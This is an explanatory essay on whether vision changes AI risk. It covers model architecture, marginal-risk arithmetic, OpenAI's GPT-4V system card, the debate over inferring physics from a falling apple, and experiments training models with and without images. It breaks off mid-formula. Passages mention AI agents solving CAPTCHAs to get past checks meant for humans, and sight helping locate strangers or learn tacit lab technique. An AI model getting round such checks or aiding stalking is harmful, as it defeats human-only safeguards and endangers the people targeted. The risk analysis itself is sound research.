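# Does giving an AI sight of images and online video change its risks?

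## What it means for an AI to gain sight

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text of its own. Developers increasingly give these systems images and video too, either to learn from or to examine while they work. "Sight" here means the ability to take in images or video in either way. An AI with sight can describe a photograph to a blind person or operate a program by looking at its screen. It may also help someone work out where a stranger lives. Developers and researchers disagree about how much sight changes the harm an AI could do.

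Suppose a program has processed only the Web's text, and its makers then give it the Web's pictures and videos. What could it learn that it couldn't learn from text? What could it, or someone using it, do that they couldn't do before? Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University came close to running this experiment more than a decade ago.

### NELL and NEIL

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began extracting facts from web pages in January 2010. Its developers supplied a few hundred categories and relations ("sport", "athlete", "this athlete plays that sport") with about a dozen examples of each. The program searched continuously for more instances, added the most likely ones to its database and retrained itself on the result. By July 2017 the database held about 117 million candidate facts, but the program assigned high confidence to only 3.81 million (about 3%).

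*NEIL* (Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2013) describes a counterpart for pictures, the Never Ending Image Learner. For each category name, NEIL downloads thousands of images from Google's image search, groups the ones that look alike and trains a detector for each group. It then runs the detectors over millions of images and counts which things appear together. If wheels keep appearing inside cars, it records that a wheel is part of a car. It uses that relationship to check new labels, since a supposed car with no wheels is probably something else. Then it repeats the cycle.

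After two and a half months on 200 processor cores, NEIL had downloaded more than 2 million images. It had extracted 1,703 relationships and labelled over 400,000 instances, using a vocabulary of 1,152 kinds of object, 1,034 kinds of scene and 87 attributes. After the sixth round of learning, people checked random samples of 500 and found that 98% of the labels were correct, but only 79% of the relationships were.

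Chen and colleagues argue that NELL needed pictures as well as its large supply of text because some knowledge is too obvious for anyone to write down. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Computer Searches Web 24/7 To Analyze Images* (2013) gives the example of sheep. Going by text alone, one would think that sheep are black, because people mention black sheep and rarely bother to mention white ones. Photographs correct the error.

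NEIL still depended on text, though. It found its pictures by entering words into a search engine, and many of those words came from NELL. The university warned that an image search for "pink" might give the program pictures of a singer instead of the colour. NELL's makers eventually added NEIL as one of several ways of classifying nouns, but it worked only for visual categories and was no use for music genres.

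### How a current model takes in an image

NEIL kept an explicit list of facts, whereas a present-day model stores what it has learned in the numerical weights of a neural network. The model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A vision-language model, which accepts images together with text and usually answers in text, must also turn pictures into vectors of the same kind.

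The software starts by cutting the image into small squares, or patches. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) describes a design that cuts an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches, in 32 rows of 32. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, converts the patches into vectors. A connector then merges the vectors from each block of four neighbouring patches into one and fits it to the format of the language model, leaving 256 visual tokens. The connector can be very small. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, it is a two-layer network, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

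The visual tokens then join the words of the user's question in one sequence, which the language model processes much as it would text. The model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder or the connector loses a digit on a label, even a more capable language model can at best guess the digit from context.

Video mostly gives a model more images to process. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that picks frames at intervals, encodes each one like a separate photograph, and puts the time in front of it as ordinary text. *WIRE* (2026) reports that Molmo2, an unrelated model, works in much the same way.

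The amount of data in video is an obstacle. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how well models locate events in a video, samples two frames a second. At 256 tokens a frame, one minute takes 30,720 tokens and an hour about 1.8 million, so developers reduce the number of tokens. Qwen2.5-VL merges frames in pairs. In one set of experiments, *TimeLens* capped an entire video at 3,584 tokens, which leaves about 30 per frame for a one-minute clip. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that such reductions can erase small objects, short events or exact times. These details matter if someone wants an AI to follow a pair of hands at a workbench.

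### Sight added late, or there from the start

In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek attached a vision encoder and a connector to its existing model V4-Flash and trained the combination further on images (IlSoftware.it, *DeepSeek V4 sorprende con la visione*, 2026). Researchers call this late fusion. By DeepSeek's own figures, performance on text tasks changed little. The version with sight scored 83.9 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 82.7 for its predecessor. The company also claims a large gain on tests that require a model to act on what an image contains (杨, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp 模型开源*, 2026).

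Late fusion can change the text model even less. *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (İnce, Martins and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipe, in which developers train only a small projector that translates the encoder's vectors for the language model. In the paper's own experiments, both the encoder and the language model stay frozen, so the language model's weights don't change. The paper also presents a way to add new kinds of input with less data. With 32 examples, the method matched a projector trained from scratch on 64 times as much data. The experiments used specialised inputs, such as satellite images and molecules. If the method generalises, anyone with a copy of a text model's weights could give the model a new kind of input with little data and without asking its developer.

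The alternative is early fusion, which mixes images and text from the start of training. Some of these models have no vision encoder. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) studies one such design, in which a single layer converts image patches into vectors and the main network learns the rest of the visual processing.

Researchers have not settled whether early or late fusion works better. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, compared 457 trained models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion, and early fusion did better at small sizes. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports a trade-off in which early fusion preserves performance on text while late fusion does better on vision, though the vision advantage halves each time the model grows fourfold. On that account, early fusion should suit large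 models best.

The two routes allow a risk assessor to make different comparisons. With DeepSeek's two versions, the assessor can compare the model before and after it gained sight. A model that learned from images and text together has no text-only version, so someone would have to train one, at full cost, to find out what the images contributed. Switching off the existing model's image input shows only what images add when the model is in use.

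### Four changes under one name

"Gaining sight" can therefore mean several things, and a system may undergo one of them without the others.

Training on images and video changes what a model knows, even if its users can only type to it. This raises the question of whether pictures hold dangerous knowledge that text lacks. Some visual knowledge, such as the colour of sheep, is harmless, but video also records tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by watching and doing.

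A trained model can also accept images from its users. These give it facts about one particular situation, such as the label on a bottle or the street behind a face, but no new general knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes an early large trial in which, by September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting 25,000 image descriptions a day through the service Be My Eyes. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards; GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.) Image input raises the questions of what people can get help with once they no longer need to describe it in words, and whether safety measures built for text still work when the request arrives as a picture.

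Nobody selects the images in a live feed. The model receives whatever passes in front of the camera, including people who never agreed to appear. *Penguin-VL* (2026) describes how the software interleaves incoming frames with the text of the conversation in one continuing sequence. A live feed lets a system monitor a place. It also lets the system correct a person while they are making a mistake, which a photograph sent afterwards does not allow.

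Finally, developers can combine sight with action, so that the model looks at a screen or a room, does something, and looks at the result. DeepSeek built its August model chiefly for agents that handle screenshots, charts and program interfaces, according to *DeepSeek добавила зрение в модель V4-Flash* (2026). The main questions are then how much the system can do without a person and which barriers stop working. CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, are an obvious candidate.

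We can learn little about the other changes by assessing only one. A model could learn from millions of instructional videos and still be unable to accept a photograph as input. Conversely, a frozen text model can receive images through an encoder and a projector without itself being trained on them, though the combined system still draws on the visual distinctions the encoder learned from its own training images.

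### Risk profile and marginal risk

A system's risk profile is the set of ways in which it could contribute to harm, each with its likelihood and severity under the safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk with some change minus the risk without it, all else held equal. If one treats the severity of each harm as fixed, the marginal risk of sight is a sum over the ways to cause harm:

$$\Delta R = \sum_h s_h \left(p_h^{\text{with}} - p_h^{\text{without}}\right)$$

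Here $s_h$ is the severity of harm $h$, and the two values of $p_h$ are the probabilities of that harm with and without sight.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI could contribute to only two harms. One is a mass poisoning, with a severity of 10,000 and a yearly probability of 0.1%. The other is a stalker finding a victim, with a severity of 10 and a yearly probability of 2%. Sight raises the second probability sixfold, to 12%, and doesn't change the first. The marginal risk is then 10,000 × 0 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.

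If sight also raises the probability of the poisoning from 0.1% to 0.11%, hardly any test could detect the change. But it adds 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to the total, as much as the whole increase in stalking. Sight can also shrink a term, for instance when a model examines a photograph of a bottle and warns the bottle's owner not to open it.

The probabilities depend on more than what a model can do. A model may be able to name a stranger in a photograph but refuse to, which keeps the probability low as long as it keeps refusing. OpenAI similarly says that a proper assessment of disinformation risk has to consider who is acting, how widely the material spreads and what other protections exist. So a finding that sight leaves a capability unchanged is good evidence, but not proof, that it leaves the risk unchanged.

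### Two opposed claims

In its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI took two positions that look contradictory. It wrote in the introduction that large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, "expand the risk surface compared to text-based language models". But in footnote 2 it wrote that "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, weapons development, system interaction, and emergent properties such as self-replication. In these areas GPT-4V inherits OpenAI's earlier assessment of GPT-4, which is why OpenAI left them out of its list of six risk areas where outside experts had given especially useful feedback.

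That claim is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI gives it as the reason these areas were "not a key focus area", and the footnote cites no measurement to support it. It also covers only the effect of accepting images as input. OpenAI says GPT-4 and GPT-4V went through the same training, on text and images from the Internet, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of anything GPT-4 had already learned from pictures. The claim also describes a model that finished training in 2022 and took still images from a user, not a live feed.

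The rest of the card gives the footnote some support. Testers found that GPT-4V misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, and that its instructions for making dangerous compounds could be wrong. A model that misreads chemical diagrams gives a would-be poisoner little help through its image input, but this argument weakens as performance improves. The footnote's reference to "system interaction" is harder to reconcile with the main text. There, OpenAI warns that solving CAPTCHAs would "enable AI systems to interact with systems intended for human use", which seems to conflict with the footnote unless the footnote uses the term in some narrower technical sense.

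*From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of OpenAI's models by Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), makes the opposite claim, that "multimodal input support fundamentally alters the risk profile of a model". They argue in a single sentence that once voice and images become ordinary ways of using a model, speaker identification, voice synthesis without consent, and mistaken inferences from images can no longer be treated as edge cases. Two of these harms involve sound, not sight, and none involves weapons. They draw on OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4o, a later model that handles speech and video in real time, and report no test of their own that compares a model with and without images.

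Both claims can be true of the same model because they concern different parts of its total risk. OpenAI's footnote is mostly about extremely severe but unlikely harms. Afridi and colleagues have in mind lesser harms that could happen every day, and a large rise in those changes a model's risk profile even if the probability of a catastrophe stays the same. The footnote's use of "meaningfully" is harder to defend. For catastrophic harms, a change in probability too small for testers to notice may still add substantial risk, and OpenAI did not say how small a change it was prepared to ignore.

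## How much could be inferred from pictures alone

What a perfect reasoner could learn from images is an upper limit on what any real model could learn from them. Neither OpenAI nor Afridi and colleagues address this limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, puts it very high. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it whenever new evidence arrives.

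### The argument for the webcam

Yudkowsky leads up to the claim with a story. Stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, one each second as seen from Earth, and people read the changes as ones and zeros. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. The people in the story, who are much cleverer than we are and have years to think, work out that the grid is probably a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and rules out the main rival theory. The third shows how the objects' motion changes, which makes them revise their theory heavily, but the fourth adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

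The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. People use only a tiny part of the information in what they see.
2. The laws of physics are short when someone writes them as mathematics.
3. A reasoner can invent the mathematics without observing anything. Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them.
4. With enough computing power, a reasoner could go through the possible laws, giving more weight to the simpler ones, and check each against the data.

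If all four hold, general relativity should come up early, since it is a fairly simple theory and fits the apple's motion. It takes at least three frames to show acceleration. Yudkowsky adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass, presumably because the bend shows the grass's weight balanced against its stiffness.

The fourth premise is modelled on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. A hypothesis's starting probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. The method needs infinite computing power, so nobody can run it, but it marks the limit of what can be inferred from data.

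Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. On average, one bit of data can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could at best narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one. Repeated data add nothing, nor do data uncorrelated with the thing in question. But he argues that people assume the limit is near what they themselves could work out.

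### What three frames contain

We can check how much of this an actual webcam would support. Suppose it takes 30 frames a second, so the interval $\tau$ between frames is 1/30 of a second. If the apple starts at height $h_0$ with upward speed $v_0$, and gravity accelerates it downwards at a constant $g$ = 9.81 metres per second squared, its height at time $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

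To isolate the acceleration, take the heights in the first and third frames and subtract twice the height in the second:

$$h(t+\tau) - 2h(t) + h(t-\tau) = -g\tau^2 \approx -1.1 \text{ cm}$$

Subtracting the distance fallen in one interval from the distance fallen in the next cancels out the starting height and speed. A dropped apple falls about 0.5 cm in the first interval and 1.6 cm in the second, a difference of 1.1 cm. If the picture is 1,080 pixels high and shows two metres from top to bottom, that difference is about six pixels, which a webcam can detect.

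However, three positions can't show that the acceleration is constant. The equation for $h(t)$ has three unknowns, $h_0$, $v_0$ and $g$, so some parabola passes exactly through any three heights, and testing the theory requires at least a fourth frame.

The frames also don't show how large anything is in metres. An apple twice as wide, twice as far away and falling twice as fast would produce the same pictures. If the apple is 8 cm wide, a reasoner that knew nothing about apples or seconds could say only that it accelerates by about 0.14 apple-widths per frame per frame.

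General relativity changes the predicted fall by a fraction of roughly $GM/Rc^2$, where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the mass and radius of the Earth, and $c$ is the speed of light. This is $7 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one part in a billion. That fraction of 1.1 cm is less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom and about four billionths of a pixel. Even with a perfect camera, the reasoner couldn't detect the correction, because it would look like a slightly different value of $g$, and the reasoner has no other way to know $g$.

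Bayes' rule shows what follows. Write $E$ for Einstein's theory, $N$ for Newton's and $D$ for the three frames:

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid N)}$$

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the last fraction is almost exactly 1 and the odds between them barely change. If Einstein's theory took 20 more bits to write down than Newton's (an invented number), Newton's would be about a million times more probable both before and after the apple falls. The frames favor both theories over rivals in which apples hover, but the choice between Einstein and Newton depends almost entirely on which theory is simpler.

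### titotal's reply

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputes a claim by Yudkowsky. Titotal takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence with no other information would have Newton's law of gravity among its leading hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. Titotal acknowledges that the claim could instead mean that the machine would invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but sets this reading aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations. Titotal is asking whether the machine could get knowledge it can use from the frames.

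Titotal accepts part of the argument, agreeing that the mathematics would be no obstacle and that the first few images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move farther than those near its edge, while some disappear round one side and others appear on the opposite side. A machine could guess from this that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, since frame 21 adds little to the first 20. In Yudkowsky's story, the returns have also diminished by the fourth grid.

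Newton's law that all masses attract one another is harder to find. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together, which to a newcomer looks like evidence against it. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the law gives a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, enough to move each apple roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (The distance titotal gives is about a tenth of that, apparently because the calculation doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such an attraction, so a webcam wouldn't record such a measurement by chance.

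To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to assume an off-screen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. titotal lists explanations that need no such object, such as the camera being aboard an accelerating spaceship or the ground exerting a constant force on everything. Even if the machine guessed that a planet was there, it couldn't tell how the planet's pull varies with distance, because the Earth's pull grows by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

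The blade of grass is no better as evidence, because its shape depends on its density and on internal structures too small for a webcam to pick up. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the sun, and astronomers needed precise instruments to get it.

In the post, titotal shows readers two pictures, an apple and a field of grass, and invites them to think about how a superintelligence might get from these to general relativity. Near the end, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. A machine that "deduced" relativity from the pictures would therefore have found a law that played no part in making them.

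### What survives of the claim

Much of this does not address what Yudkowsky wrote. He said that relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but one "under direct consideration". A defender in the discussion under *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (2009) reads the claim the same way, as saying that the machine comes up with relativity and notices that it is consistent with the apple's motion. That claim is much easier to defend, but it is also weak, because an accelerating spaceship is consistent with the apple's motion too.

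The spaceship helps Yudkowsky's argument a little. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A machine that considered both explanations for the apple's fall might also consider whether they were the same. That would give it a way to come up with general relativity, but no evidence for it over Newton's theory.

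In the comments on titotal's post, one reader objects that general relativity also predicts Newton's formula for gravity, to a very close approximation. The machine would need Mercury's orbit to consider Einstein's theory only if Newton's were the default, and the reader sees no reason it should be. titotal answers that Newton's equations take far fewer symbols and are much easier to compute. The reader replies that a law can be short to state but hard to compute, and that Einstein's equations fit on one line for someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal then concedes that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. A machine with three pictures has none of that knowledge, and the reader doesn't defend the three-frame claim itself.

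Another commenter on the post reports that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at only about 500 bits. Three uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels hold about 22 million bits, so the amount of data isn't the obstacle. But a full explanation of the frames also has to include a camera, an apple and a planet of a certain size. According to a further comment, these particulars take many more bits than the laws do. A reasoner that penalised length might therefore accept clumsier laws if they allowed a shorter description of the scene.

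In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky warns against assuming that the evidence scientists needed to reach a theory is the least anyone could need. He imagines an Earth where physicists add correction after correction to Newton's theory until someone unifies them all into general relativity. Those physicists would then insist that nobody could have reached the theory from Mercury's orbit alone. The warning is fair, and Einstein did finish his theory before astronomers had measured the bending of starlight, but he could also read more than two centuries of other people's physics.

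### What pictures add to text

So would almost any AI that gains sight today. It has read the physics textbooks and has no need to derive general relativity from an apple. A commenter on *That Alien Message* makes the same point about an AI that could read the Internet. For such a system we need to know how much pictures add to text, and information theory has an exact formula for this, the chain rule:

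$$I(W;T,V) = I(W;T) + I(W;V \mid T)$$

Here $W$ is the world, or whichever part of it we are unsure about, $T$ is the text and $V$ is the visual data. The term $I(W;T)$ is how many bits, on average, reading the text removes from our uncertainty about the world. The last term, $I(W;V \mid T)$, is the average further reduction from seeing the visual data after reading the text.

For example, suppose that four laws of motion are equally likely (2 bits of uncertainty) and that a bottle is equally likely to be on any of eight shelves (3 bits). A textbook states the law, and a video shows both the law at work and the bottle on its shelf. The textbook gives 2 bits of information and the video gives 5, but together they give only 5 because both include the law. For someone who has read the textbook, the video adds only the 3 bits about the bottle.

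More intelligence can't overcome this limit. Pictures can only remove the uncertainty about a law that text has left, and textbooks leave almost none about how apples fall. Ordinary video is unlikely to settle many of the open questions in physics, because the competing theories usually predict the same pixels, as Einstein's and Newton's do.

Text can also make a picture more informative. Suppose a laboratory keeps a poison in either its red vials or its blue ones, with equal probability. To work out whether the vial on the bench is poisonous, a stranger needs both a photograph showing its colour and a manual stating which colour holds the poison. Astronomers similarly work out what a star is made of from its light, but titotal points out in the comments that they can do this only because of physics that people learned on Earth. Reading also solves the apple's problem of scale, since a system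 that recognises an apple and knows the usual size of one can convert pixels into centimetres.

One commenter on *That Alien Message* listed things an AI might learn from a video of a falling rock, including the strength of gravity where it was filmed, the density of the air and the design of the camera. Others doubted parts of the list, because a webcam's resolution may be too low to show air resistance and its three colour channels discard most of the spectrum. Nearly everything on the list concerns one planet or one device rather than a general law. Physics textbooks already give typical values for the Earth's gravity and the density of its air, so a video could at most refine those figures for one spot. It could add more about the particular rock and camera, which textbooks don't describe.

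Pictures should add little about general laws for a system that has read the textbooks. They could add a great deal about particular places, objects and techniques that nobody has written down, such as which valve in a plant is open or how a technician tilts a flask. The system can't work out these details by reasoning alone, because the same laws allow the valve to be open or shut. If this is right, the worry is that a system could learn where someone lives or how a skilled person does a delicate job, rather than that it could deduce new physics from video.

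The formula ignores how much computation an inference takes, and it counts bits without regard to their importance. One bit about whether a door is locked may matter more to a burglar than a million about the texture of the wall. The formula also assumes an ideal reasoner that has already learned everything it can from the text. A real model may miss what a picture shows, or may learn from a picture something it failed to pick up from its text. Pictures can therefore teach a real model facts that would add zero bits for an ideal reasoner, and only training models with and without pictures can show how often this happens.

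## What training on images and video adds to text

A model trained only on text makes a good control, because whatever it has learned about how things look must have come from words. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, discuss using language models in this way to work out how much of people's concepts comes from language and how much from the senses. The same comparison works for AI. If a text-only model does as well at a task as one that also learned from pictures, the pictures added little for that task.

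Pictures could add knowledge, such as what colour a chemical turns, and video could also add skill, the ability to carry out a sequence of actions. The evidence on knowledge is quite different from the evidence on skill.

### What text-only models know about the visible world

Text-only models know more about colour and space than one might expect. Colour scientists use a space called CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models reproduce part of this geometry in the way they arrange colour words internally, and other researchers have since reported similar results for other language models, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a related finding by Patel and Pavlick (2022) that text-only models could reason about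 navigation with words like "left" and "right".

Text-only models also answer many questions about how objects behave correctly. Each question in the PIQA test describes an everyday goal and asks which of two methods would achieve it. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a fairly small text-only model got 78.4% right, where guessing would give 50%. An otherwise similar model also trained on images got 77.8%.

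Text-only models match human ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through sight, touch or movement less well than they match ratings of more abstract properties. But *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning on some of these sensory and movement ratings substantially improved a model's performance on the task, so part of the gap may arise because models haven't learned how people use the rating scale. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) points out that people can also partly answer such questions from language. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed strongly with human raters, although GPT-4 had trained on images and so isn't a text-only control.

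Training on images doesn't reliably give models the sensory knowledge they miss from text. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models on sensory contrasts between words. Most scored between 50% and 70%. The vision-language models did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. The best score, 72%, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018. Image input hasn't given models good spatial sense either. As of October 2025, leading models were much worse than people at recognising different views of the same object (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

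### Do text models and image models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for why models trained only on text learn so much about the visual world. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on the same internal representation of the world as they grow, whatever kind of data they learned from. If this is right, sight should matter less as text models get larger, because a large enough one would reach the same representation without it.

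Their evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures to choose from. The average number of matches fell from about 1.35 out of ten with 1,024 pictures to 0.08 with 15 million, or about one match for every twelve pictures tested.

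Vision and language models agree more about which items are similar in a small collection because each item has few close neighbours to choose from. If the collection contains only three cars, both models will match each car with the other two. With a million pictures, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues always counted 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

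Two later papers report results more favorable to the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had also found that agreement stops rising with newer language models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it keeps rising if the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between text and image models is still well below agreement between two models of the same kind.

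*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes further by intervening inside the models. For each word, its method finds the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The researchers took such a direction from a text-only model, rotated it to fit a vision-language model, and added it to the tokens for one region of an image. The vision-language model then named a different object in that region and nowhere else. However, the experiments only swap one kind of object for another, and Koepke and colleagues also find agreement at that level. A text model may well have a concept of a pipette in roughly the right place, but that doesn't mean it has anything corresponding to the angle at which a technician holds one.

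### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI published an early comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave GPT-4 a large set of exams twice, once with the pictures and once with a meaningless file name in place of each picture. These are some of the scores:

| Exam | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 |
| AMC 12, mathematics (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |
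| AMC 10, mathematics (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section (out of 60) | 36 | 38 |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |

These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. A correct answer on the AMC is worth six points, so the model with images got about two more questions right on one paper and one fewer on the other. The four-point gain on GRE Verbal, which contains only text, gives an idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The table also provides little evidence about the effect of training on images, because withholding pictures only during a test measures how much seeing them helps the model on that test.

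### Training with the pictures blanked out

A team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent has twice trained models from scratch with and without images.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, the team gave every model the same 250 billion tokens of text and added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. They did this at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the weights that a model uses for any one token). These are the largest model's final scores, in per cent, on tests made up entirely of text:

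| Test | Text only | +25 billion | +50 billion | +75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| SpatialEval (mazes and maps described in words) | 36.0 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 41.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 57.8 | 56.8 | 56.7 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.8 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.0 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 40.8 |

When images and video were added to training, general ability hardly changed, while spatial reasoning improved. The spatial gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the text-only model had scored 40.3 on SpatialEval one checkpoint earlier and then dropped. Still, multimodal models scored higher fairly consistently at the larger sizes.

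When a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, training on images also leaves less of it for text. The team estimates that a model with the largest share of images needs about 17% more total computation than a text-only model to predict text equally well.

The extra data in this design included captions and articles as well as pictures, so the improvement could have come from the additional text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, controlled for this by training pairs of models on the same examples in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length in their place.

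The two versions predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Across sizes and budgets, blanking the pictures changed the error by between −0.1% and +0.13%, averaging very close to zero. Average scores on 15 general language tests were also close. We'd expect this from the formula given earlier for what pictures add to text, if web text already contains most of the information about the things it describes.

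On 15 spatial tests, again given entirely in words, the largest model scored 44.3% with pictures and 39.9% without. The advantage wasn't steady across sizes. It was 3.6 points for the second-smallest model, about 1.2 points for two of the larger ones, and absent for one of the six. By type of task, the average gains over the largest model's training were:

- 2.9 points for working out where things are;
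- 3.0 points for following routes;
- 5.2 points for planning sequences of moves;
- close to zero for spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense.

In the planning test, the model has to write instructions for rearranging a set of blocks into a given tower. The picture-trained model solved 27.6% of the problems, compared with 21.0% for the blank-trained model. The blank-trained model more often gave legal instructions that never reached the goal, typically because it stopped too early. The picture-trained model more often tried to pick up a block that had another block on top of it. It seems to have got better at aiming for an arrangement, but not to have learned this basic physical constraint.

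Pictures helped least with physical common sense, which is surprising because people usually say text leaves out this kind of knowledge. One possible reason is that both versions learned only by predicting words. The picture-trained model could use an image to predict its caption, but nothing in training required it to predict what an object would do next. The images were also still, and the largest model was far smaller than the systems that companies sell. Wu and colleagues warn that their fits don't show whether a new training run would give the same result.

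### When text ability falls

Some researchers have found that training on images makes a model worse at language. The clearest cases come from BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 million words and tested whether they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The text-only model scored 75.2%, while a model also trained on images scored 71.4%.

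In the version with images, captions replaced half of the text. Transcripts of speech to children rose from 28% of the original text to 57% of what remained, and Simple Wikipedia and film subtitles disappeared. Hotta and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same captions without the pictures, using a variant design that reuses its layers. It scored 5.7 points below its text-only counterpart. Adding the pictures back recovered about 1.9 points, though three training runs are too few to rule out a true effect that is zero or slightly negative. The captions, rather than the pictures, probably caused the drop.

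Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, found the same thing at a scale thousands of times larger in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and compared it with models that also received 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model that received raw video without captions predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model. Images with captions made predictions worse than any other visual data did, though only slightly, and the harm tended to be greater when the captions differed more from ordinary web text. On a second collection of text that differed from the training data, all the models trained with visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model.

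If a model's ability at some dangerous text task drops after a developer adds images to its training, the developer can't conclude that the images made the model safer. The drop may come from the text data removed to make room for the images, in which case better data would reverse it.

### How to learn actions from a video

Video shows what somebody did, but it usually doesn't record the actions in a form that a machine can copy, such as which key a player pressed or how hard a cook squeezed. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers got around this problem for the computer game Minecraft.

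1. They paid contractors to play the game while software recorded the screen, the keyboard and the mouse. This gave about 2,000 hours of video with the actions attached.
2. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at a stretch of video and infers the actions behind it. It identified key presses with about 91% accuracy.
3. They collected about 70,000 hours of suitable Minecraft video from the Internet, had the inverse dynamics model label every frame, and trained another model to imitate the labelled players.

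This works because inferring an action is much easier than choosing one. Write $o_t$ for the picture on the screen at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The inverse dynamics model estimates

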